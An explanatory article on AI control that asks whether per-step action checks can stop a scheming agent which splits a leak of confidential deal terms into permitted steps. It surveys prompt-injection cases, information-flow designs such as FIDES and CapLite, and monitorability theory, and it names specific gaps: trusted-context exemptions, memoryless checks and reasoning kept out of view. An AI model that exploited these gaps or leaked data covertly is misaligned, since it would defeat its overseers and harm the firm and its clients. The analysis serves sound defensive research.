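# Can checks on single actions stop a scheming AI model that splits harm into permitted steps?

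## What the question is, and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to read files, search databases, run commands and send messages on someone's behalf. Developers usually place a safeguard between the model and its tools to allow or block each action before it takes effect. The safeguard may be a fixed rule, a second model or a human reviewer. It suits actions that are harmful in themselves, such as wiping a company's database. It has much less evidence to judge by when harm comes from a combination of actions that are each permitted.

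Decomposition means splitting a harmful goal into parts that each look harmless. Most research on it concerns how a dishonest user or planted text can mislead a model that has no harmful aim of its own. A scheming model pursues a harmful aim of its own and hides it, so it would do the splitting itself, without anyone misleading it.

### The agent loop and the place of the check

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes an agent as essentially a language model run in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, called the harness, builds a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model then either writes a final answer or makes a tool call, which is a request for a single action, such as reading a file or sending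 an email. The harness executes the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer, and one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before then.

To use a file or a mail server, the model writes a request, which the harness carries out. A per-step check reviews the request before the harness acts on it. A rule, a classifier (here, a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) or a person allows or blocks one proposed action at a time. In the agent-building toolkit from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, a request can pass through six stages in a fixed order: code the developer has attached, rules that deny, rules that require confirmation, the session's general permission mode, rules that allow, and a function the developer supplies to decide any remaining cases. If a request is denied, the model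 receives the refusal instead of the tool's output. According to Anthropic's documentation, it then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not continue.

Many of the rules check only the pending call, or that call and a flag from earlier in the session. Typical examples, according to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), block payments above a threshold, limit the agent to a list of tools, or require the user's approval before any deletion.

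A classifier can consider more than the action it is checking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced a classifier as the default check for new sessions of its coding agent on several subscription plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose or the tools' output. Anthropic removes the prose so that the agent cannot argue the classifier into a bad decision, and the output because it can contain planted instructions. The classifier can therefore take earlier calls into account, although it rules only on the next action. Without the tools' output, it cannot compare the text of an email with the file the text came from. Claude Code also turns to a human after three denials in a row or twenty in a session, but a plan made up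 of allowed actions adds no denials to either count.

A permitted action is one that the per-step check allows, whether or not it does harm. A session is one continuous run or conversation of an agent. Each session has its own context, which is the material in the model's current input. The trajectory is the ordered record of messages and tool calls in the session. The context and trajectory can differ. When the context fills up, Anthropic's toolkit replaces older messages with a summary, but a developer can archive the full record, which a monitor could then read.

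### An office agent with two reasonable permissions

An AI agent at a firm that advises on company takeovers might be allowed to read confidential deal files so it can prepare summaries for staff, and to email outside partners so it can arrange meetings and send documents. Both permissions are reasonable, and removing either would make the agent less useful. The agent would need both to leak the terms of a deal, because it would have to read them and then email them to someone who should not have them.

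Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue for policies on whole sequences of actions, using the example of a database read followed by an external email. They point out that the read is harmless by itself, but the two steps together may carry data out of the firm, and inspecting either step alone doesn't show this. Ordinary access control allows or blocks each kind of action regardless of what came before. A content filter can detect a social security number in an email, but not that the agent had just read a restricted deal file. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, uses nearly the same example and notes that the agent breaks no individual permission.

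*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) gives a general reason for this. Defamatory text is harmful no matter who asked for it, but whether an action does harm depends on how much authority the user granted and where the instruction came from. The text of the tool call contains neither. For example, an email that names a purchase price is routine if the recipient is a party to the deal, and a leak if not.

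The structure also has a compact formal statement. *SEAM* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer through its screens, requires that the instruction I and every screen oᵢ be harmless on their own and that the whole be harmful:

harm(I) = false; harm(oᵢ) = false for every i; harm(I, o₁, …, oₙ) = true.

*SEAM* applies this to what the agent reads, and *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives a version for what the agent does. A sequence of actions a₁ … aₙ is locally authorized if each action passes its check in the state in which the agent takes it. In the simplest kind of failure, a locally authorized sequence violates the policy that governs the whole sequence. In the office example, a₁ is reading the file and a₂ is sending the email.

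### Three sources of the same leak

The two calls can come about in three ways, and the record of calls may look the same in all of them.

An employee may want the partner to have the terms. The employee asks the model for a summary of the deal file and, several requests later, for a note to the partner that includes the summary as background. Only the employee knows the whole plan, which the model receives in pieces. Pramod and colleagues define such an attack as a series of sub-requests that together accomplish a harmful goal, although none does so alone. The harmful tasks in their benchmark have between three and thirteen sub-requests, with a median of seven. A user can also spread the sub-requests over several accounts, so that no single session contains the plan. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation.

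In another case, the employee is honest but the partner is not. A document from the partner contains a hidden instruction for the agent to add the deal terms to its reply. This is a prompt injection, which is an instruction planted in material the agent reads and meant to redirect the agent. A model that follows such an instruction is called an injected model, and it has no harmful aim of its own. The employee does not know what the instruction's author is planning.

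Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and to send the external auditor only the summary totals. A planted note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks for approval to send the report to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable. A reviewer who sees only that request cannot spot the problem, because it depends on where the attachment's contents came from and on the restriction the user stated at the start. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, as opposed to a local violation, which is visible in the proposed call itself.

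In the remaining case, everybody in the office is honest, as is the partner. The employee asks for a summary of the file in the morning and a scheduling email to the partner in the afternoon. The model has its own aim, which the leak would serve, and it works the terms into the email. The model has the whole plan, and perhaps nobody else does. It also chooses the steps, whereas an injected model carries out steps that somebody else chose.

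| Source of the plan | Who knows all of it | User messages | Tool results | Model's reasoning | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User who splits a request | The user | Yes, in pieces | Not necessarily | Only if the model notices | Yes |
| Planted text | Its author | No | Yes | Possibly, as the reason for a step | Yes |
| The model's own aim | The model | No | No | Possibly, unless the model keeps it out | Yes |

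*Where a trace of the plan could appear, by source.*

A monitor that looks for suspicious requests or planted instructions will therefore detect nothing when the danger comes from a scheming model. Pramod and colleagues argue that monitors should check what the agent does, whatever the source of the danger, since only the agent can turn a harmful intention into a harmful act. That seems right, but when each action is permitted, the evidence of harm is faint because it exists only in the combination of actions.

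Developers can also monitor a model's reasoning, the text in which it works out what to do next. Anthropic describes this as complementary to checks on actions. A check on actions can catch a model that conceals its reasoning if some action breaks a rule, and a reasoning monitor can catch a model whose actions all look harmless if its reasoning reveals the intent. Neither would catch a scheming model that uses only permitted actions and keeps its plan out of its written reasoning. Anthropic lists a model with its own goal among four causes of dangerous actions, alongside prompt injection, overeagerness and honest mistakes, but wrote that it did not see such models in practice at the time. Whether models form such goals is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

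### Recall and false positives

Two numbers describe how well a check or monitor works. Its recall is the share of harmful items it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags.

Suppose the office agent runs 10,020 sessions in a year, of which 20 leak deal terms and 10,000 are harmless. A monitor flags 15 of the leaking sessions and 100 of the harmless ones. Its recall, the share of leaking sessions it flags, is 15/20, or 75%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless sessions it flags, is 100/10,000, or 1%. Somebody has to read 115 flagged sessions to find 15 leaks. A more sensitive setting would catch more leaks but also flag more harmless sessions, so recall means little without the false-positive rate. Pramod and colleagues therefore report recall with false positives held to at most 10% of harmless trajectories.

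Even a low rate of false blocks per action can be a nuisance over a whole session. In its account of how it built auto mode, Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls. If a session contained 100 harmless actions and errors were independent, the chance of at least one false block would be 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 33%. Real errors probably cluster, so the true figure may well be lower. Anthropic reduces the disruption by letting the agent continue after a block and look for another route.

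Recall is also measured over a unit, which in these tests is the single action. For its 2026 announcement, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, a recall of 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. On 52 dangerous actions that Anthropic had earlier collected from real sessions, the classifier's recall was 83%. The classifier's results are respectable for actions that are dangerous on their own, but they don't measure how well it would catch the office leak, where neither the read nor the email need count as a dangerous action.

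For decomposition, the items have to be larger, such as sessions or whole campaigns, meaning all the sessions that serve one plan. Brown and colleagues count a campaign as caught when the monitor refuses at least one harmful request in it, and they count false positives over harmless conversations. Their recall is therefore a different quantity from recall over single actions, even when the percentages match.

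### Two questions, and an indirect kind of evidence

Do per-step checks work against a scheming model that takes only permitted actions, and what does a wider view add? A session monitor judges the trajectory so far instead of only the latest action. A cross-session monitor combines evidence from several sessions or accounts. If per-step checks fail, whether a wider view is useful remains an open question, because it might catch the leak, or catch it only at a false-positive rate that no office would tolerate.

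Very little of the evidence comes from models that scheme. In most experiments, a person or a script splits the task. Muruaga uses a script to insert a prepared attack call after the agent's first legitimate one. This tests the safeguard independently of how well the model resists manipulation, but the model plans nothing, and Muruaga leaves alignment out of scope. Pramod and colleagues take their split requests from an existing dataset and warn that good results on it are not evidence of robustness to an intentional adversary. In the experiments of Brown and colleagues, a model does divide up the work, but the experimenters gave it the whole task. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tests defences against prompt injection, not against a hostile model.

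Applying such results to a scheming model requires an argument, and that argument is stronger when a scripted sequence gets through than when it is blocked. A check based only on the pending call gives the same verdict no matter who planned the call. Some checks also use labels that record where data came from, but these labels don't record who planned the call either. So if a scripted sequence gets through, the same sequence from a scheming model would too, provided the model is able and inclined to produce it.

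A monitor's success on a dataset carries over less well to a real scheming model. The dataset contains only splits that people thought of, while a scheming model would choose its own steps, perhaps with some knowledge of the monitor. But the model might be easier to catch if its plans are worse than those in the dataset, or if it reveals them in its reasoning, which a script does not have. How much weight to give each possibility depends on models' abilities and inclinations, which tests of the safeguards alone cannot establish.

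## What defences against injected instructions assume about the model

Designers of a security system usually state a threat model, which sets out who may attack, what the attacker can access, and which parts of the system they assume are secure. In defences against prompt injection, the attacker is an outsider and the model is the target. If the model itself is the attacker, some parts of these defences still work and others do nothing. The design documents are detailed enough to show which parts still work.

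Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, an agent design from Microsoft. They assume that the user's messages, standing instructions, tool descriptions and language models are trustworthy. Their adversary can tamper with data that tools fetch from outside and can observe the effects of some tool calls. They note that a model may also misread the user or make needless calls when the data is sound, with consequences similar to those of an attack. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, build on FIDES and also assume that the user, planning model and tools can be trusted. They attribute the same threat model to CaMeL, another widely cited defence, and leave hallucinations and misread tasks out of scope.

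### How FIDES decides on a tool call

FIDES uses information-flow control, which attaches a label to each piece of data and passes the label on to whatever a program makes from it. Each label has an integrity part, which is "trusted" or "untrusted" depending on whether an outsider could have written the data, and a confidentiality part, which names the people who may read the data.

When data from two sources combine, FIDES keeps the stricter value of each part. One untrusted ingredient makes the result untrusted, and only people who may read every ingredient may read the result. With ⊔ for "combined with":

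trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

It is hard to tell which parts of a prompt shaped a model's answer, so FIDES gives the answer the combined label of everything in the prompt. This is safe but restrictive, because a context's label can only get stricter. Once an agent has read one web page, everything it writes afterwards counts as untrusted. *APPA* (2026), a later design, adds ways to recover, because a single untrusted read would otherwise leave the agent unable to finish the task.

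FIDES reduces the problem by hiding data in variables. If a tool returns data with a stricter label than the current context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planner can pass that name to another tool, and ordinary software fills in the content when the tool is called. If the task requires reading the content, the planner can send the variable to a quarantined model, which has no tools and whose answer goes into a new variable. The planner can also open a variable itself, but its context then takes on the variable's label. FIDES can also limit the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, and a policy may let the planner act on that answer, since one bit leaves hardly any room for a planted instruction.

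Before a tool call takes effect, FIDES can apply two rules, which Kolluri and colleagues call "trusted action" and "permitted flow". The trusted-action rule allows a consequential call only if the decision to make it came from a trusted context. The permitted-flow rule allows a call that sends data out only if every recipient is permitted to read the data. An operator can require both rules for a tool, or accept either one.

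Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks with planted instructions. Without the rules, an ordinary agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o carried out 152 of the planted instructions and FIDES carried out 21. With the rules on, neither carried out any. The rules therefore gave the guarantee, while the variables mostly helped the agent complete more tasks under them. On banking tasks, the ordinary agent's completion rate fell from 98.8% to 37.5% when the rules applied, whereas FIDES completed 52.5% under the same rules.

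### The office agent under the two rules

Suppose the deal file is labelled as trusted, with the employee and the director as its only permitted readers. The agent has the file in its context and is about to email the outside partner.

| What the agent is doing | Label of the context | Trusted action | Permitted flow | If either rule is enough | If both are required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying planted text in a document from the partner | Untrusted; employee, director | Fails | Fails | Blocked | Blocked |
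| Leaking the terms for its own reasons | Trusted; employee, director | Passes | Fails | Allowed | Blocked |
| Proposing a meeting time, with no terms in the email | Trusted; employee, director | Passes | Fails | Allowed | Blocked |

*Three emails to the same partner, judged by their labels.*

FIDES stops the injected model under either setting. The scheming model's leak and the harmless scheduling email have identical labels, so any rule based on these labels has to allow both or block both.

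In their tests, Costa and colleagues allowed an email to be sent if it satisfied either rule. They reason that if the model sends confidential data to an outsider from a trusted context, no attacker influenced the decision, so the breach "can be assumed to be intentional". This is sensible if only the user or an attacker could intend the breach. But a scheming model could intend it too, and the exemption would then allow the email that the rules should stop. Kolluri and colleagues use the same exemption for tools that send data out.

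One of the banking tasks shows the same gap without any bad intent. The user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent looked only at the trusted amounts and dates, not the untrusted descriptions. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password. Costa and colleagues point out that this broke no policy, because the context had stayed trusted. The labels don't show whether the decision was careful or honest.

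Requiring both rules would stop the leak, and using variables could let the agent complete more tasks under them than the table suggests. FIDES could hide the deal file in a variable as well, because the file has fewer permitted readers than the employee's request. The quarantined model would write the summary and the employee would receive it, but the planner would never see the terms. An email proposing a meeting would then pass both rules, while an email containing the summary would carry the file's label and fail. This would hold whatever the planner's goals were. But Costa and colleagues created variables only for untrusted data in their experiments, so there are no figures for how many tasks an agent could still complete this way. The approach would not work for tasks in which the planner must read the confidential text to decide what to do next.

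### Explicit secrecy and safety properties

Costa and colleagues claim two kinds of guarantee for this sort of enforcement. One covers safety properties, which forbid some bad event and which a run can break only at an identifiable step, such as "No outside email after the agent has opened the payroll file." The FIDES rules apply to the latest call and its labels, but they note that the software could easily keep the labelled history of a session and check rules on the whole sequence.

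The other guarantee is explicit secrecy, a notion from Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, in *Explicit Secrecy* (2016). Roughly, one takes a single run of a program, keeps the steps that copy or transform data, and ignores the decisions about which steps to take. If the remaining steps leak nothing, the run satisfies explicit secrecy. For an agent, let g be the combined effect of a run's tool calls on stored data, and let d₁ =ʟ d₂ mean that two sets of stored data look the same to an outsider. The requirement is that g must not make a visible difference out of a hidden one:

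if d₁ =ʟ d₂, then g(d₁) =ʟ g(d₂).

Copying the purchase price into an email to the partner violates this, because two deal files with different prices would produce two different emails.

The definition leaves out what an observer can learn from the agent's choice of steps. In an implicit flow, a program reveals a secret without copying it, for example by writing 1 when the secret is true and 0 when it is false. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an observer of the sequence of tool calls may be able to infer limited information from the agent's decisions. They judge a stronger guarantee too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible write after a confidential read.

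How much this omission matters depends on whether the program is hostile. Russo, Sabelfeld and Li (2009), in *Implicit flows in malicious and nonmalicious code*, found that implicit flows are often harmless in nonmalicious code, where nobody can use them to leak secrets efficiently. They argue that defences should track these flows in malicious code, where an attacker can exploit them. Schoepe and colleagues likewise warn that ignoring implicit flows is unsound, especially when the attacker controls the code. For ordinary software, the omission seems a reasonable trade-off. Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript*, found that lightweight tracking was enough for most of the security problems they studied, although some privacy-related code needed more.

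An agent resembles the nonmalicious code if its model is well-meaning and the malicious code if its model is scheming. The analogy is loose because nobody can tell what a model will decide by reading its source code, but settling for explicit secrecy is clearly harder to justify when the model is hostile.

The guarantee can still hold if the model is hostile, because the formal argument requires the model to be deterministic but not well-meaning. It treats the model as a function that maps a conversation to a next step. If permitted flow is mandatory and the labels are correct, a hostile model cannot copy the deal terms into an email to the partner. The labels must also cover every route the data can take. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal treatment of agents and information flow, cautions that such a guarantee holds only where data is tracked, and that tracking is rarely complete.

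### Six ways to keep planted text away from decisions

The quarantined model in FIDES comes from a wider family of designs. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six patterns meant to ensure that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input cannot trigger any consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models, so each pattern protects the agent by limiting what it can do.

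| Pattern | How it works | What untrusted text can no longer do | If the planning model is the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Reach the model through tool results | Partly survives: the list still binds, but the model may pick an action nobody asked for |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside data | Add or replace a tool call, though it can alter what a planned call contains | Fails: the adversary writes the plan |
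| Map-reduce | An isolated model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and code or another model combines the answers | Affect how the agent treats other documents | Survives if fixed code combines the answers, fails if a model with tools does |
| Dual model | One model plans and holds the tools, and a second model without tools reads the untrusted text | Reach the model that holds the tools, though it can corrupt the values passed along | Fails: the adversary holds the tools |
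| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Change the program, though it can alter the data inside it | Fails, unless something other than the model checks the program or its data flows |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Steer the reply from within the prompt | Fails: deleting the prompt does not delete the model's own aim |

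*The six patterns. The last column is an inference from how each one works, since Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider only injected text.*

Most of these patterns protect one decision-maker from outside influence and then trust it. In one example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the user's boss. Before it sees any calendar entry, the assistant commits to reading the calendar and emailing the boss. An entry planted by an attacker can then distort the text of the email, but it cannot add a tool call. This limits what an outsider can do, but if the planner is the adversary, it can write a harmful plan from the start.

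A fixed plan lets a reviewer inspect an agent's steps before it acts, which isn't possible if the agent improvises. But the reviewer has to consider the steps together. In a case study of an assistant that manages files, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an agent can combine commands that each look innocuous into something unsafe, even if it has committed to those commands in advance. They are concerned with combinations caused by planted text, but a scheming planner could choose one too.

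Formal proofs show the same dependence. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives machine-checked proofs about plan-then-execute agents. It compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is secure if it has no leaks that the reference agent doesn't also have. This definition separates intended disclosure from injected disclosure. For example, suppose an assistant may send its owner's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. If a planted instruction makes it send the calendar, it still counts as secure, because an ordinary request would have had the same result. If it also sends a password-reset code, which the plan never sends, it counts as insecure.

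If a scheming planner writes "read the deal file, then email the terms to the partner" into the plan, the reference agent runs the same plan and leaks the same terms, so the office agent is secure by this definition. This is consistent with Dongol's proofs, because he assumes a trusted planner and puts the planner's correctness out of scope. He also excludes agents whose model chooses each call as it goes along, as in the ordinary agent loop, because they have no fixed plan to compare against.

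### When the agent's own model writes the policy

Some defences rely on the model even more directly, by having it write the rules that software then enforces. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tests four of them. CaMeL has the model write a program, and an interpreter tracks where each value in the program came from. Progent has it write a policy on which calls the agent may make. IPIGuard has it write a graph of the tool calls the task needs, and DRIFT has it write an expected sequence of calls with a checklist for their parameters. Xu and colleagues ran all four on 15 open-weight models, 13 of them small (between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters), with 929 attacked AgentDojo episodes per model. They compared the results with those of an undefended agent and of their own design, also called CapLite, in which the model writes no policy.

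| Defence | What the model writes | Successful attacks, of 13,935 | Models with at least one, of 15 | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2,322 | 15 | 50.2% |
| Progent | Policy on allowed calls | 676 | 14 | 40.6% |
| IPIGuard | Graph of tool calls | 435 | 13 | 35.7% |
| DRIFT | Call sequence and checklist | 214 | 11 | 34.9% |
| CaMeL | Program | 20 | 3 | 27.2% |
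| CapLite | No policy | 0 | 0 | 29.0% |

*Results from Xu and colleagues for one standard type of attack.*

Progent's policies erred in both directions, letting attacks through and blocking between 25% and 77% of the write calls that agents attempted under attack. CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks, but with one model 68% of its programs would not run. DRIFT stopped every attack on four models, but this is less impressive because those agents completed fewer than 10% of their tasks. Larger models did not reliably write better policies. Within the Qwen3 family, the success rate of attacks against Progent rose from 3.0% for the smallest model to 14.2% for the largest, as the larger models followed planted instructions more often.

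These figures come from models that were trying to write sound policies and failed. None of the models stood to gain from a loophole, so the figures don't show how often a scheming model would write a bad policy. They are also weak evidence about the strongest models, for which all four defences were mainly designed. The study's underlying observation, that enforcement is only as sound as the policy it enforces, still applies. A capable model with a hidden aim might write policies that run perfectly and contain the one permission it needs.

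In CapLite, fixed code, not the model, derives the policy from the tools' formal descriptions. The model commits to its write calls, such as sending or paying, before it reads any tool result. The code then allows a write only if the recipient, amount, account or web address appears exactly in the user's request, or if the user confirms it. When Xu and colleagues removed this check on eight of the models, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. They state that their guarantee holds whatever instructions the model follows. The check on recipients would also constrain a scheming model, which could not email anyone whom the employee had not named or confirmed.

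In the office example, though, the employee names the partner in the request to arrange a meeting, so the partner would pass the check as a recipient. CapLite doesn't constrain the text of a message, so an email to the partner containing the deal terms would also pass.

### Limits that bind a hostile model

It would be unfair to fault these defences for not doing what their designers never promised, since their threat models are explicit and prompt injection is a pressing problem in its own right. Much of the protection they offer also does not depend on why the model makes a call. An agent without an email tool cannot send email, and an agent cannot add recipients to a list that the operator has fixed. A mandatory permitted-flow rule stops labelled data from going to the wrong person, whether a planted note or the model itself prompted the attempt. *APPA* already counts hallucination and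 flawed reasoning, alongside prompt injection, among the dangers that flow control should contain.

Dongol's main theorem covers a monitor that permanently withdraws every tool an injection could misuse as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content. Under a few conditions on timing and on what the attacker can observe, planted text then cannot cause any additional leak through single calls. A scheming model would lose those tools too, but not in a session where it reads only the firm's own files, because those files don't trigger the withdrawal.

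The guarantees that don't help against a scheming model are those that rule out outside influence on a decision. They still hold, but such a model can choose harmful actions without any outside influence.

This affects how much human review an operator can safely remove. Many agents ask a person to approve each consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues show that flow control can greatly reduce the number of requests. With OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo, an ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals across the tasks it completed. FIDES, which uses flow control, needed about 19 because it requested approval only for calls that broke a policy. Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, also shows the planner the labels and policies so that it can find a plan that needs no approval. With o4-mini, it needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES.

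Letting consequential calls from a trusted context go through without review does not weaken security against prompt injection, provided the labels and policies are right. With a scheming model, skipping review is less clearly a gain, because the model can act in a trusted context. A planner that knows the policies can also use them for its own purposes. Kolluri and colleagues write that flow control can replace human approval for security purposes but not in general, since it cannot guarantee safety against every error a model might make, such as a hallucination or a misreading.

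An operator who worries about scheming as well as injection could keep human approval, or require both rules, for the few tools that can do serious harm. FIDES can already require both rules, but in their tests Costa and colleagues used this setting for only one of the 27 tools for which they list a policy, a tool that adds participants to calendar events.

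## What a check can and cannot enforce, in theory

Some limits on a safeguard come from the information it uses, however well it is built. That information may be the pending action alone, the session so far, or several sessions together. The proofs of these limits don't depend on why an agent acts, so they apply equally to scheming and honest models.

### One bit of memory

A check is memoryless if it allows a fixed set of actions and blocks all others, whatever the agent did earlier. An action here means the whole tool call, including the recipient and text of an email. A rule, classifier or human reviewer is memoryless if it decides from the pending call alone, however good its judgement.

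Suppose the firm wants the office agent to be able to read the deal file and to email the partner, but not to email the partner after reading the file. None of the four possible sets of allowed actions achieves this. If the set contains both actions, the check allows the read and then, because the set has not changed, allows the email. If the set omits either action, the agent can never perform that action.

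| Check | Read only | Send only | Read, then send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows nothing | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Allows reading | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked at the send |
| Allows sending | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked at the read |
| Allows both | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Remembers one bit | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked at the send |

*The four memoryless checks on two actions, and a check with one bit of memory.*

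The check needs to remember only one bit, which starts at 0. Reading the file sets the bit to 1, and the check allows an email to the partner only while the bit is 0.

A memoryless check still can't reliably stop the sequence if its decisions are partly random. If a classifier allows the read 99% of the time and the email 99% of the time, at least 98% of read-then-send sequences get through. A classifier that is more accurate on single actions lets more of these sequences through, because it allows harmless reads and harmless emails more reliably.

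The proof requires the email to be acceptable when no read comes before it. If the email quotes the purchase price, a filter with that price on its list could block it without any memory. A check that looks up an account balance before approving a payment is not memoryless in the sense used here, because the balance reflects earlier payments.

A single bit is also crude, because once the agent has read the file, it cannot email the partner even to propose a meeting time. FIDES records more detail in its data labels, so it can allow such an email if the confidential text never entered the agent's context.

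### What a monitor of one run can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider determined what a monitor can enforce by remembering past steps, if it watches one running program and can intervene only by stopping that program when it is about to break a policy. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later, or about what it would have done in other circumstances.

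Each run must therefore satisfy or break the policy independently of other runs. The monitor must also be able to apply the policy to an unfinished run. If the steps so far are unacceptable, the monitor has to stop the program, even if later steps would have put things right, because the program might end before it reaches them. Finally, every run that breaks the policy must do so after a finite number of steps. Policies that meet these three conditions are called safety properties. Schneider proved that no monitor of this kind can enforce a policy exactly unless it is a safety property.

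A monitor cannot enforce some safety properties by stopping programs. "Nobody may wait more than ten seconds for the printer" is one, because stopping a program does not stop time from passing. This exception matters little for ordinary restrictions on actions. One of Schneider's own examples, which is nearly the office rule, forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file, and a machine with two states enforces this. Basin et al. (2012) also classify access rules that depend on history as safety properties.

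Rules that require something good to happen eventually fall outside the class. A monitor can stop a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except deliver the goods, but it cannot make the seller deliver them. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) notes that a gate that refuses a wrong booking and lets the agent carry on likewise cannot force the right booking. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, extends Schneider's result to agents whose actions are irreversible. His example is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. A monitor that could hold a payment back until the confirmation arrived could enforce this rule, but a gate that has to allow or block the payment at once cannot.

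A defence against decomposition within a session is still possible. When an agent splits harm across permitted steps, the harm is usually complete at some particular step, so preventing it is a safety property. A session monitor can then block that step if someone has described the harm and the monitor stores enough information about earlier steps. *Sapien* (2026) implements this idea almost literally. Its policies describe acceptable sequences of tool calls, and it allows a call only if the history, including that call, forms the beginning of an acceptable sequence.

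It is also not hard to combine rules of this kind. Schneider points out that several monitors working together enforce all their policies at once. But a monitor that blocks everything also satisfies every safety property, so his theorem shows which policies can be enforced but not how much useful work a system can still do under them.

### Violations that show only when runs are compared

The rule "The partner must learn nothing about the deal from the agent's emails" is not a safety property. Schneider explains that whether information flows from a secret to an output depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different. One run contains only one value of the secret, so a monitor can't check the rule by watching that run. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on all emails after the agent reads the secret, but this also blocks emails that reveal nothing.

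*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gave a general theory of such policies. A hyperproperty is a condition on a whole set of runs rather than on each run separately. Another of the paper's examples is a limit on the average response time over all runs of a system, so whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

Pandey and colleagues apply the theory to agents. In their example, a scheduling assistant may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy at other times. In one run the user has an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another run the same slots are free, but the meeting is a confidential job interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Both offers are proper, since both slots are free. Only the comparison shows that the secret reason affected the offer. For any two runs t and t′ that have the same request and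 the same authorised information, the policy requires

disclosed(t) = disclosed(t′).

A run compared with itself always meets this condition, so any run on its own complies. A monitor that receives one run at a time and never flags a compliant run can therefore never flag anything. Pandey and colleagues prove that this holds whatever model or method the monitor uses. When they had nine language models judge the steps of these runs one by one, eight never blocked a step in 30 trials each, and the other blocked a step in three of its trials. When the models were given both runs side by side, eight flagged the pair in all 30 trials and the other flagged it in 17.

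Comparison gives weaker evidence if the agent's choices are partly random. An honest assistant might also have offered slot 11 by chance, so establishing a leak takes many runs, and the evidence is still statistical. It can be simpler to prevent the leak by having the assistant write its proposals from a calendar that omits the reasons. The reasons then cannot influence the proposals, though the proposals may be less useful.

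Clarkson and Schneider also give an example that is closer to harm spread over sessions. A system stores a secret in k shares, all needed to reconstruct it, and the policy forbids the system from outputting all k shares across its runs. A run that outputs one share does not violate the policy, but k runs that together output all the shares do. They call this type of policy k-safety, and they prove that a k-safety policy for one system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies running side by side. In practice, this suggests merging the records of k sessions and treating them as one long run. If nobody knows in advance how many shares there are, no fixed k is enough.

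The two examples call for different remedies. The k runs that give away the shares all take place, so a cross-session monitor with a joint record could catch them. In the scheduling example, the assistant may see only one calendar, once. Even a complete log would not contain the other run, so somebody would have to produce it by running the assistant again with a different reason for the meeting. Monitoring across sessions therefore helps against harm that an agent spreads over sessions, but it does not by itself reveal whether a secret influenced a choice.

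### Rules that depend on history

Finance had access rules that depended on a person's past actions long before there were AI agents. In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), Brewer and Nash formalised one for market analysts whose firm advises competing companies. They group files by company, and companies by line of business. An analyst may open a file if they have already opened files on that company, or have opened none in that line of business. For example, an analyst who has not opened any files may start with either Oil Company A or Oil Company B, but then loses access to the other while keeping access to Bank A.

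Fixed permissions cannot express this rule. Brewer and Nash tried to reproduce it in the Bell-LaPadula model, a military scheme that compares labels on people with labels on files. They could capture the analyst's free first choice or the restriction that follows from it, but not both.

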